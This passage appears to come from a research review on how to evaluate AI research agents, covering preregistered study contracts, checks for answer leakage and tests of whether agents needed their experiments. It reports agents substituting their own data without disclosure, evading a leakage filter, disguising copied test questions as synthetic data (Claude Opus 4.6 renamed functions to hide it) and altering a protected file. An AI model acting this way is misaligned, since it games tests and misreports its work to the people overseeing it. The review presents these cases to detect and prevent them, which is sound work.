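| GPT-5-mini | 69.2 | 48.7% |

The benchmark shows that a better plan need not lead to a better conclusion, though the models tested are now old. The agent running on o3 wrote the best plans, but the one running on GPT-5 reached the right conclusion more often. Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to GPT-5's tendency to leave details for the execution stage. They also list departures from the plan as one cause of wrong conclusions.

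The agents could inspect the new data before writing their plans, so the benchmark tests their planning better than it protects against hindsight. Hofman and colleagues say that before registering, a researcher may look for missing values or check the range of a variable, but should not examine how the variables relate to the outcome.

### Study contracts

A plan has little force if the agent can edit it, or if a later change to a configuration file makes the computer run something else. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose study contracts to deal with both problems. A contract treats the approved study as a fixed object with eight parts:

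C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π)

Q is the question and the permitted scope of the claim, D is the exact data, A is the methods to compare, and M is the metrics and decision rules. R lists the expected runs, O lists the evidence each claim needs, and H records who has approved what. Π contains the rules for changing the plan during the study.

When a person approves the contract, the system computes digests (short codes that change if a file is altered) for the written study and the software that turns it into runnable jobs. If either changes, the approval lapses. The agent can read the contract, carry out the work and propose a new version, which needs its own approval. Digests show only that files have not changed, so the evaluator must check separately that the software translated the study correctly. The evaluator must also keep the logs where the agent cannot rewrite them.

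The contract must also specify which details the agent may change freely. Changing a file path is normally harmless, but changing the batch size (the number of examples the model processes at once) can affect how training proceeds. Waks and Glocker therefore leave each contract to specify whether a run with a different batch size is still part of the approved study.

The system can similarly limit a claim's scope. If the agent has tested the schedule on only one model, the system can allow a claim about that model but block one about language models in general. A person can sometimes waive a requirement for evidence, but only if the claim is narrower.

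A human must approve the study, grant any waiver, authorize the use of data and release the final claims. The agent may draft all four decisions, but the person must confirm their identity through a channel the agent does not control, and a "yes" in the chat does not count. In an audit of the prototype, the system refused 11 of 14 unauthorized actions, and the audit did not test the other three. Other parts, including rules for stopping early, have been specified but not implemented. Even a complete contract would show only that the agent ran the approved study, which could still be a bad one.

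### What judges miss without the contract

Waks and Glocker wrote eight pairs of study packages, each pair with one clean package and one containing a single fault. They showed each package separately, without the approved contract, to 18 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain.

| Fault in the altered study | Judges that flagged it (of 18) |
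|---|---|
| Executed set-up differs from the approved one | 18 |
| Methods receive unequal seeds, budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim of wide validity rests on internal evidence | 17 |
| Files needed to rebuild the study are incomplete | 17 |
| Content of the executed jobs has changed | 16 |
| A file's digest does not match its recorded value | 16 |
| Data split and grouping are undeclared | 2 |
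| A required file of results is missing | 1 |

Most judges noticed faults that left a contradiction in the package. They almost never flagged the two faults that left something out, which they could catch only by knowing what should have been there. No judge called an altered study clean. Of the 144 judgements on altered studies, 104 reported a defect, 32 were abstentions and eight failed for technical reasons. The judges also abstained often on clean studies, in 63 of 144 judgements, and raised one false alarm.

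A simple program caught all eight faults without a false alarm, but comparing it with the judges is not fair because only the program had the approved study and, for each pair, the rule that would expose the fault. The judges were also told that absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect, which may have discouraged them from flagging missing items. Waks and Glocker wrote all the test cases and have not yet run a version that gives the program and the judges the same information.

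A simple argument supports their main point without the experiment. Suppose one contract requires a certain file and another makes it optional. An agent could submit the same package, without the file, under either contract. No judge who sees only the package, however capable, can know which contract applies, so abstaining may be the right answer.

### Counting the runs that failed

The list of expected runs prevents a common error in averages. Suppose that the schedule test has 24 jobs, each of which trains the model with both schedules from one seed. Twenty finish, with a mean reduction in loss of 1.0%, and four crash. An agent that averages only the finished jobs will report 1.0%. If each failure counts as f, the mean over all the planned jobs is

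(20 × 1.0 + 4f) / 24.

Under the plan's rule, f is zero, so the mean is 20/24, or 0.83%. That is below the smallest useful effect of 0.9%, so the claim fails, although a mean of 1.0% might have passed.

Zero is not always the right value. If the new schedule made training unstable, the crashes are its worst results, and zero may be too high. With f = −1, the mean falls to 0.67%. If the machine lost power, the failure is not evidence about the schedule, and a retry is fair as long as the record shows one planned job with two attempts. Waks and Glocker don't insist on dividing every average by 24, but the rule for missing results should be set before the results are known, and the record should account for all 24 jobs.

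Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, tested such a list on 30 simulated sales between AI buyers and sellers, committing to all 30 before running any. With every final record present, their program passed the study for completeness. When they withheld the last record, the other 29 still formed an intact chain, but the program changed its verdict to inconclusive because an expected record was missing. The list cannot reveal runs done privately before the commitment, and in this test a single operator controlled all the keys.

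### Room for exploration

In open-ended research, the best next experiment depends on the last result, so a plan that fixed every step would remove the reason for using an agent. Waks and Glocker argue that the evaluator should instead fix the rules for how the agent may adapt. For the schedule, the rules could let the agent try any 40 schedules on the text set aside for choosing among them, then require it to submit one for the sealed test. The agent would need new approval to use another dataset.

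Rules can also depend on results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and switches to harder questions if it is above 90%. Hofman and colleagues divide registration into two stages. Researchers fix the problem and metric before training, then fix the finished model before testing. Hofman and colleagues tried this with six doctoral students, several of whom needed reminders to commit to a choice. Half the students, when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, described plans that involved going back to the test data.

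Brain Researcher shows how a search can lead to a proper test. Chen, Lu and colleagues used it to study an AI model that predicts brain responses to sounds. The system compared many categories of sound and proposed that the model's later layers represent speech and tool noises more similarly than its early layers do. A researcher approved this hypothesis and froze the analysis before anyone evaluated new recordings. The hypothesis met the criterion on all three new sets of 48 sounds. Three of four further sound collections showed the same pattern, but the statistical test across collections was inconclusive. The claim therefore has good support for new sounds from the original collections but remains open for other collections.

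A finding is confirmatory if it comes from a test that the plan specified in advance, and exploratory if it comes from the search. An agent may report an exploratory finding as something it observed in particular data after a stated number of attempts, and may propose it as a hypothesis. It should not present an ordinary significance test as if this had been its only attempt, or claim that the effect holds for new cases. That claim requires a new plan and data not used in the search. The final test of the schedule takes 48 five-minute runs, or four hours.

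## Check for leakage

A carefully planned test can still mislead if the agent has seen the answers. In the schedule test, an agent that could read the sealed text while choosing among its 40 schedules might pick one that works well only on that text. Answers can reach an agent through its model's training, the web, a bug in its own code, repeated scoring on the test, or files that contain the answers or the scoring program.

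Whether looking up a published medical answer counts as leakage depends on the claim. The lookup is acceptable if the claim is that the agent can find answers online, but it invalidates a claim that the agent can work them out from the evidence.

### Answers memorized in training

The easiest check is to compare dates. If a finding first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end), the model probably hasn't memorized it. This check works only for recent findings, and developers' stated cutoffs may not account for all the data added in later training.

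For older findings, the evaluator can ask the question with all tools switched off. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports this test on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. One model answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four attempts. On 335 new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2%, although human searchers needed about as much effort for both sets.

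A model that answers correctly without tools may have seen the question in training, or it may have inferred the answer from general knowledge of the subject. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026), in *BioStudyBench*, gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers that appeared after its training cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it matched the direction and significance of 83% of those that reported an effect. It matched only 16% of the null findings, because it usually predicted an effect. A wrong answer does not rule out leakage, since an agent may recognize a memorized answer once it starts work.

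A positive result is easier to interpret in some probes than in others. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that screen security warnings, gave three models only the file name of each test case and asked whether the code was vulnerable. The names contained no clues, so accuracy well above 50% would have been strong evidence of memorization. The models scored between 49.8% and 51.6%. This rules out a memorized link between names and answers, but a model could still recognize the code itself.

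Rewording the questions is another easy check. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in law and ethics but by only 2.1 in history. A large drop suggests that a model relied on familiar wording, though the new wording may also be harder to understand.

Statistical detectors test whether a model is unusually confident about questions it has seen. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, which raised its scores by 8.8 points more than clean training did. At first, one detector ranked a seen question above an unseen one 89% of the time (chance is 50%). After a short period of reinforcement learning, every detector did worse, although much of the false gain remained. When the team contaminated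 models that could already reason, most detectors performed close to chance. A negative result from these methods is therefore only weak evidence that a model has not seen the benchmark questions.

An evaluator can test how well a contamination audit works by contaminating a model on purpose. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes training a small model with a known share of benchmark questions and comparing it with a matched clean model, over five pairs of runs. If the audit misses contamination at that level, a negative result on another model is weak evidence that the model is clean. This calibration requires several training runs and is much harder for a closed model, which outsiders cannot retrain in the same way.

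### Answers found during the run

An agent with web access may find the test itself online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on six medical benchmarks. They mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, and could inspect every search it ran and every page it visited.

They looked for three signs of leakage, from least to most severe. A program flagged links to sites that host datasets or exam questions, such as Hugging Face and Quizlet. It then measured the longest passage that each visited page shared with the question, since a long match suggests that the page contains the question or its source. A language model then judged whether the page also gave the answer. Compared with human labels on one benchmark, the model found 83.3% of the exposed answers and raised no false alarms. On another benchmark, people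 confirmed about 95% of its flags.

| Benchmark | Questions whose answer the agent found | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on questions with no flagged link |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| MMLU (medical) | 42 of 544 | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| HLE (medical) | 3 of 149 | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 40.6% | 37.6% |

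On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found an exposed answer and 79% of the time just after. The effect on whole benchmarks is less clear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, which corresponds to the difference on HLE. But the agent found explicit answers to only three HLE questions, which can account for at most two points. The questions with flagged links may simply have been easier. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on questions without such links.

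Leakage can also be common without changing a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, which draws its questions from the kind of medical articles Valyu searches. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the check for each combination of agent and benchmark. The check requires a full log and a judge to read every visited page, but commercial agents often reveal only their final links.

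Running the same questions with the answers blocked gives a better estimate of the inflation. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write the conclusions of 268 Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence) published after the models' cutoffs. One condition filtered out Cochrane pages, pages that mentioned the review's title, and search results published after the review. With the filter, factual quality scores fell for all eight systems, by 0.020 to 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best system, o3-deep-research, dropped from 0.508 to 0.337.

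Some of this fall may come from losing legitimate evidence, because the filter blocked any web page containing the word "Cochrane". In a check of 150 tool outputs, it caught about 97% of the leaks, and about 93% of its removals were correct. It missed only indirect leaks, such as news reports about a review. The filter needs continuing work to stay effective. Agents had retrieved the reviews even when told not to, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by recalling a review's identifier and requesting the article from a database. Jung and colleagues then closed that gap.

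BioStudyBench takes a stricter approach. Its 25 tasks come from biomedical papers first published between July and September 2026, after the latest stated cutoff of any tested model. An agent receives a neutral question and must find public data, analyse them and report an estimate. It needs the older literature to understand the data, so Li and colleagues restrict searches by date instead of removing them:

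- The search tools send the cutoff date with every query, then check the date of each record again. This second check matters because databases may list a paper with an incomplete date as published on January 1.
- They remove links to later papers that cite a record, and block the target paper by its identifiers and web addresses.
- General web search is off, and the agent's programs can contact only approved sites for data and software.
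- The paper's findings stay outside the agent's working environment.
- After each run, an audit looks up every paper the agent encountered or cited from memory and flags any published after the cutoff.

None of the 8,071 records returned across 17,429 tool calls was dated after the cutoff. This is good evidence that the date filter worked, but older records could still have contained clues, and the models could have seen the findings in training. To measure prior knowledge, Li and colleagues also ran every task without data or tools. The models passed 24–51% of tasks that way, and access to data and tools added 32–55 points.

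These controls take a lot of work to set up. The team screened 404,019 records to get the 25 tasks, which will no longer be new to models trained on data from after September 2026.

An agent's stored notes can also leak answers. Some systems collect advice from past competitions on Kaggle, which also supplies many test tasks. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that developers of these systems often don't report whether they excluded winning solutions to the test tasks. Learning from earlier tasks is legitimate, so the remedy is to order tasks chronologically and give the agent only material that the target task could not have influenced.

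### Test data mixed into training

An agent that has never seen the answers can still leak them into its own method through a programming error. Researchers made such errors long before agents did. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields and sorted the errors into eight types. By 2025 the count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, according to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026).

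| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Measuring accuracy on the training data |
| Joint preprocessing | Filling in missing values using training and test data together |
| Joint feature selection | Choosing input variables by how well they predict the test outcomes |
| Duplicates | The same record in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
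| Leakage from the future | Training on later data and testing on earlier data |
| Related cases | Images of one patient in both sets, when the claim concerns new patients |
| Biased test sample | Excluding borderline cases of autism from a test of diagnosis |

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies claiming that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a far older method. Every such claim failed because of leakage, and once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better. Reading the papers alone would not have revealed any of the errors.

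Agents repeat some of these mistakes. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that agents often join training and test data before preprocessing them, a habit common in Kaggle code, where the goal is to do well on one fixed test. In *ML2B* (2025), an automatic analysis flagged under 10% of 2,520 programs written by language models, and about 4% remained suspicious after false positives were removed.

Static analysis checks code quickly without running it. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* cites a tool that identifies three kinds of leakage with 92.9% accuracy, and proposes software that blocks leaking steps from running. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent that uses a language model to check the data-preparation code before each run and rewrite any part that leaks. None of these tools can reliably determine whether a feature is legitimate, because that requires knowing what information a user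 would have when making the prediction.

Finding a leak does not show how much it matters. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares several leaks across eight prediction tasks. Rescaling all the data together, or filling gaps with a median taken from all of it, had almost no effect on average. Duplicates, joint feature selection and target encoding consistently inflated scores. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in it. If the only case from a postcode is in the test set, that average is the case's own outcome. The evaluator should therefore correct the leak and run the study again, which usually takes one more training run. The claim stands if the corrected result still passes.

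### The label-noise test

Luo and colleagues devised a test that can reveal leaked answers without anyone reading the code. They secretly flipped a random 20% or 30% of the test labels in their invented task, which involves accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

Suppose a classifier is right about a share a of the sequences. With 30% of the labels flipped, its answer matches the label if it is right and the label is intact, or if it is wrong and the label is flipped. Its measured accuracy is therefore, on average,

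0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a.

Even a perfect classifier, with a = 1, scores only 70%. Nobody can predict which labels are flipped, so an honest method cannot reliably exceed that ceiling. With 20% of the labels flipped, the ceiling is 80%.

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each had 20 runs. Six of the 40 runs scored above the ceiling, but none had trained on the test labels. One was an Agent Laboratory run that scored 71.0% against a ceiling of 70% and had used only part of the data. The other five came from The AI Scientist v2, and three of them scored 100%. In these runs, the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated. The finished papers did not always disclose this.

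A score above the ceiling may mean something is wrong, and someone must read the code to find out what. A small excess can also be luck. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.5 points on the full 10,000 test sequences but 1.4 points on 1,000, so a score of 71.0% on a sample of 1,000 is weak evidence of a problem.

A score below the ceiling is even weaker evidence. If an agent copies a share q of the test labels and its classifier guesses the rest, the measured accuracy is q + 0.5(1 − q), which exceeds 70% only when q is above 40%. Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 54%, so the test could have missed a considerable leak in them. It also missed another Agent Laboratory run, which used synthetic data but scored only 66%.

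The test requires control of the data and at least one extra run. It also makes real progress harder to detect, since a true 5-point improvement appears as only 2 points when 30% of the labels are wrong.

For ordinary studies, Luo and colleagues tested a language model as an auditor on 200 projects, half of which contained leakage, much of it added by hand. The auditor was right 45.5% of the time when it was given only the paper, and 80% when it was also given the logs and code. With the full record, it still wrongly flagged 22% of the clean projects. If 4% of real projects contained leakage, about six in seven of its flags would be false alarms, so a person would need to confirm each one.

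### Repeated looks at the test

An agent can use test scores to select its result without training on the test data, as Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 did. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) uses the term "multi-test leakage" for repeated evaluation on the same test data.

The run record should show how often the agent scored its work on the test and whether it made any changes afterwards. These scorings are easy to count if the scoring program keeps its own log. A high count means the agent could have chosen among versions of its work by their test scores, but it doesn't measure how much this inflated the result. A count of one is reassuring only if the agent could not have scored its work on copies of the test elsewhere.

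The evaluator can measure the inflation by scoring the finished method once on fresh data and comparing the two results. A large drop suggests that the agent fitted its work to the visible test, provided that the new data are equally difficult. A small drop may be noise. With 1,000 new items and an accuracy near 80%, the fresh score alone has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the comparison cannot rule out slight inflation. Most of the work is in collecting enough fresh data, which the agent must not see before its next attempt either.

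### Answers and scoring code within reach

An agent may also find the reference answers in its working folder, or read the scoring program and write an output that satisfies it. The simplest check is to search everything the agent can read. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a scan of the files, model calls and event logs from test runs on seven tasks. The scan produced 348 hits, and a person who read them found no leaks. Many hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for examples they invented.

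The scan is easy to run, but reading the hits takes time. If the evaluator confirms a hit, they must remove the file and repeat the run, even if the agent seems not to have opened it. The scan can also miss an answer stored under an unexpected name. The evaluator can easily test whether the scan works by planting a harmless decoy file beforehand.

Reference solutions can leak through a project's version history, which is easy to overlook. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used exposed reference solutions, either in the version history or through web search. The developers removed the history from the affected tasks, then used a model and human reviewers to examine every run. They found no significant cheating of the kinds they looked for.

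Such reviews are necessary because an agent can disguise what it has copied. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents try to improve a language model by training it further. A model that audited their code raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Some agents had put test questions into the training data and labelled them as synthetic examples. Claude Opus 4.6 once tried to hide the copying by adding a suffix to the function names, but kept the same logic and test cases.

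### What each defence gives up

| Defence | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks | Memorized and published answers | Realism: success may not carry over to real research |
| Unpublished questions | Memorized and published answers | Scale and reuse: experts must supply them, and they lose their value once public |
| Sealed tests | Selection on test scores and direct access to answers | Feedback: the agent cannot learn from its errors on the test |
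| Near-duplicate search | Copies shared by training and test data | Completeness: it needs access to both sets and misses some paraphrases |

Synthetic tasks offer the most control, because the evaluator knows every correct answer and can flip labels. They are useful for studying whether an agent leaks data, but they provide little evidence of whether it can make a discovery in medicine. Shadow evaluations use unpublished questions because these are more realistic.

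A sealed test works for both real and invented problems, but a model may have memorized a public dataset before it was hidden. Searching for near-duplicates is easy when the evaluator has both sets of data. Exact matching is not enough, since *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites work in which it missed paraphrased test items. Comparing items by similarity catches more copies, but someone must then decide which similar items are harmless.

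The schedule test needs only the last two defences. The agent trains its small model from scratch, so the evaluator can search the entire training text for passages that also occur in the sealed text. The evaluator should keep the sealed text and the scoring program on a machine the agent cannot access.

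## Test whether the agent needed its experiments

An agent can report a correct result that did not depend on its experiments, even when there was no leakage. It may have known the answer from the start, or made a good first guess and then run experiments that only confirmed it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents routinely ignore evidence they have gathered.

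In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) measured how often this happens on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. Each question came with data that supported the correct answer. Agents running on three Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then edited the data in two ways, removing the evidence in one version and making it point to a different answer in the other. Agents answered the original question correctly and also responded to both edits in only 41% of cases. When asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, one agent noticed that this gene was missing from the edited data but named it anyway because it was "the only option left".

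In ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but when they recognized the genes they often seem to have relied on what they already knew.

Editing the evidence works well when the agent analyses an existing dataset. For agents that run their own experiments, the Discovery Certification Protocol from Ning and colleagues withholds the experimental results from other agents and tests whether they can still reach the same score.

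### The three gates

Before the run, the evaluator registers the model, starting information, tools, budget, baseline and pass thresholds. The agent then does its research and commits to a final artifact before anyone reveals its sealed score.

**Gate 1** tests whether the artifact has a useful gain over the baseline. The evaluator scores both on the same sealed data, and the lower confidence limit for the gain must be at least the smallest useful gain.

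**Gate 2** tests whether fresh agents, called challengers, can match the result without experiments. Challengers have the same model, tools and budget as the original agent, and they receive everything it had at the start, plus the exact text of every web page it read. They do not receive its run history, and their own actions return no new measurements. The run history includes any measurement the agent obtained by choosing an experiment, but not examples supplied at the start.

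A challenger recovers the result if its artifact is valid and scores at least x − ε, where x is the original artifact's sealed score and ε is a small tolerance fixed in advance. The challenger may use any method, and one recovery is enough to fail the gate. Suppose the new learning-rate schedule lowers the loss by 1.3% and the tolerance is 0.2 percentage points (both numbers invented). Any schedule that lowers the loss by at least 1.1% would then count as a recovery, even if it has a completely different shape.

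A model could plausibly recover the result here without running the experiments, because its training data includes a great deal about learning-rate schedules. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) also cites work in which models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance before anyone had tested either idea.

The challengers must not see the original agent's best code either. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes an earlier test that hid the record of past trials but left agents the current best program and its score. That test can show whether the record helps an agent improve a good program, but the agent still benefits from the past experiments because they produced that program. Gate 2 also differs from an ablation of the method, which would identify the part of the schedule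 that lowers the loss but not whether the agent needed experiments to find it.

An artifact that passes the first two gates earns the verdict Core. **Gate 3** is optional, and passing it earns a second verdict, Evidence. The evaluator takes a saved state of the run, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and starts pairs of fresh agents from it. One agent in each pair receives the true results of its own experiments, while the other receives neutral replies with no useful measurements. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the effect of the feedback, and its lower confidence limit must exceed a preset minimum.

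A further check compares two kinds of neutral reply on tasks that agents can solve from the starting information alone. The wording of the replies should make no difference on these tasks. If it does, the replies themselves may be helping or hindering the agents.

### What zero recoveries can show

Let p be the probability that one challenger recovers the result. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to α, the error rate chosen in advance:

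(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

Ning and colleagues used 96 attempts and an α of 0.01. If an audit has no recoveries, the recovery rate is therefore at most 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 0.0468, or about 4.7% per attempt, with 99% confidence. This is below the protocol's 5% limit for these audits. Showing that the rate is within that limit takes at least 90 attempts (ln 0.01 / ln 0.95 = 89.8).

| Attempts, none successful | Upper bound on the recovery rate | Chance of missing a route that works 1% of the time |
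|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.2% | 74% |
| 90 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 96 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 192 | 2.4% | 15% |
| 384 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 459 | 1.0% | 1% |

The last column is 0.99ⁿ, the chance that n attempts produce no recovery when challengers can recover the result 1% of the time. With 96 attempts, 38% of audits will pass the result and the other 62% will fail it, so the same result can get either verdict by luck. Developers who want a pass also have a reason to register as few attempts as the limit allows.

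Luck is a more serious problem when the original score was a fluke. Suppose experiments contribute nothing, and any agent reaches the score 1% of the time with or without them. Gate 2 would still pass the result in 38% of audits. Only a comparison with agents that receive feedback, as in Gate 3, can distinguish a result that depended on experiments from a lucky one.

The bound also applies to a single attempt. At a recovery rate of 4.7%, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 62% chance of recovering the result.

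### The Yacht and Ionosphere audits

Ning and colleagues ran two audits on real datasets, Yacht (hull and speed data for a prediction task) and Ionosphere (radar signals to classify). In both, the agent studied how four on/off choices, such as whether to rescale the inputs, affect the performance of a data-analysis program. Of the 16 possible combinations, the agent started with results for two, measured eight more and predicted the remaining six.

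Its artifact was the completed table of 16 results. The score measures how well the table reproduces the 32 changes in performance from switching one choice at a time. A table scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if its errors are, on average, as large as the changes.

| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| Original agent's score | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score that counts as recovery | 0.718 | 0.605 |
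| Best challenger's score | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| Recoveries by challengers | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Fresh runs reaching the target with true feedback | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Fresh runs reaching the target with neutral feedback | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 99% interval for the feedback effect | −0.08 to 0.57 | 0.09 to 0.78 |

Both artifacts passed Core. The fresh runs with true feedback show that the original agent could easily have failed, especially on Yacht, where 21 of 30 runs fell short. Yacht's 30% success rate is still well above the 4.7% bound for challengers.

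Both audits were inconclusive on Evidence. The lower limit of the interval for the feedback effect had to reach 0.30, and both fell well short of it. With the protocol's interval method, 30 pairs can meet this requirement only if at least 23 agents succeed with true feedback and none succeed with neutral feedback.

The check on neutral replies was also inconclusive. In the Yacht audit, one agent altered a protected file, so only 59 of the 60 pairs were usable and the audit was incomplete. In the Ionosphere audit, one of the 60 pairs disagreed, and the resulting interval of −0.095 to 0.129 extended beyond the permitted range of ±0.10. Even 60 matching pairs would have given an interval of ±0.095, so one mismatch was enough to prevent a pass.

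The inconclusive verdicts are therefore weak evidence against the feedback. A standard paired test on the Yacht results, nine successes against none, gives a p-value of about 0.004, although nobody preregistered it. Feedback probably helped in both audits, but 30 pairs were too few to show that the effect was as large as the protocol requires.

The design also made some of the gain automatic. The evaluator copied the eight measurements into the original agent's table, so the agent had to predict only six results, while each challenger had to predict 14. When Ning and colleagues filled those six entries with the average of the two starting results, the table scored 0.299 on Yacht and 0.426 on Ionosphere. The agent's predictions added another 0.469 and 0.229, so it did more than collect measurements. But a challenger is very unlikely to match a result that consists largely of measurements it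 cannot make, and an open-ended project may not separate measurements from predictions so clearly.

Two artificial tasks gave cleaner results. In one, the agent chose indexes to speed up a database, and in the other it searched 32,768 recipes for a simulated catalyst. Neither audit had a recovery in 96 attempts. In both tasks, all 30 agents with true feedback reached the target, while none of the 30 with neutral feedback did. Both results passed Core and Evidence, though the database result passed Evidence only after the team corrected an error in its checking program.

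### Choosing the neutral feedback

An agent may do better over several rounds simply because it has more chances to think. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, separated this effect from the value of the feedback. They had two Qwen models write tests for programs over three rounds. The true feedback listed which faulty programs each test had caught. The placebo feedback kept the same format and similar counts but shuffled which test had caught which fault.

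Compared with independent attempts, true feedback lowered the share of faults caught by 6.1 points for one model and raised it by 2.7 for the other. The placebo lowered it by 6.2 points for the first model and raised it by 3.2 for the second. Without the placebo, an evaluator would probably have credited the second model's gain to the feedback. The placebo preserved some information about overall progress, so the experiment does not show that feedback is useless.

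In the two real-data audits, Ning and colleagues used a more obvious neutral reply, an empty list labelled "no-measurement". An agent that reads this may stop trying, which would exaggerate the value of true feedback. The check on neutral replies could easily miss this, because it compares two empty replies with each other on tasks that don't require measurements.

Shuffled results have the opposite weakness, since they can mislead an agent that trusts them. In Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, shuffling made little difference. Agents picked genes to test over five rounds. On one dataset, those running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On three of the other four datasets, they found slightly more with shuffled results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports a similar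 test with newer models, in which agents could see which genes they had already tried but not the results. Every language model tested did worse without the results. The two studies used different models, data and controls, but they suggest that an evaluator should not assume a new agent ignores feedback because an older one did.

Even a clear effect in Gate 3 would not show that the agent reasoned well about its results. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) let a language model adjust a program that predicts the effects of protein mutations. The program received 96 new measurements in each of six rounds, and it kept learning from them whether the model gave advice repeatedly or only in the first round. Across 36 datasets, repeated advice had no detectable advantage over the single recommendation. So although the project needed the new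 measurements, it may not have needed an agent to keep interpreting them.

### What a pass leaves open

The recovery bound holds only for the registered model, prompt and budget. The challengers in the real-data audits ran on a DeepSeek model at a low effort setting, with at most three sessions of four minutes each. A stronger model, or the same model with a better prompt, might recover either result. An evaluator can repeat Gate 2 whenever a new model appears, but if the result is already public, the new model may reproduce it from its training data.

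Challengers may also fail because of the set-up. Each audit therefore included 45 control agents. In the Yacht and Ionosphere audits, a control agent only had to copy a marker from one file to another and finish. All 45 succeeded in each audit, which shows that the agents could read and write files but is weak evidence of how well the challengers searched for a solution.

Ning and colleagues designed the tasks and ran the audits themselves, and no independent authority has certified the results. Anyone can recheck the verdicts with a program that, according to PyPI's *DCP Audit*, confirms that the saved files are intact and recomputes the decision from them. The program does not rerun the agents or establish who ran the experiments, so a developer could still pass off invented records as real if they were consistent.

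The audits cost only $39 for Yacht and $33 for Ionosphere because the original runs took about 90 seconds of model time. Larger projects would cost far more to audit. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model use for their table-data project, so 96 challengers with the same allowance could cost up to $288,000. Ten challengers would cost at most $30,000, but ten failures would only put an upper bound of 37% on the recovery rate. A few attempts are still worthwhile because a single recovery would show that an agent could have reached the score without the experiments.

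### Results that other agents recover

A recovered result can still be useful. In one of the protocol's test cases, an agent working on a packing problem scored 0.935, against 0.914 for the baseline. A challenger with no feedback scored 0.936. The agent's solution is still a real improvement for someone who needs to pack more efficiently. But the case gives a laboratory little reason to pay for the agent's experiments, since the challenger did slightly better without them.

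Independent attempts are a cheaper way to test whether an agent needs its history. The evaluator asks a model for many solutions without showing it earlier ones, then keeps the best. Unlike Gate 2, this uses scores to choose the winner, so it tests only whether the agent benefits from learning between attempts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared this approach with ShinkaEvolve, which repeatedly gives a model earlier programs to improve. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems.

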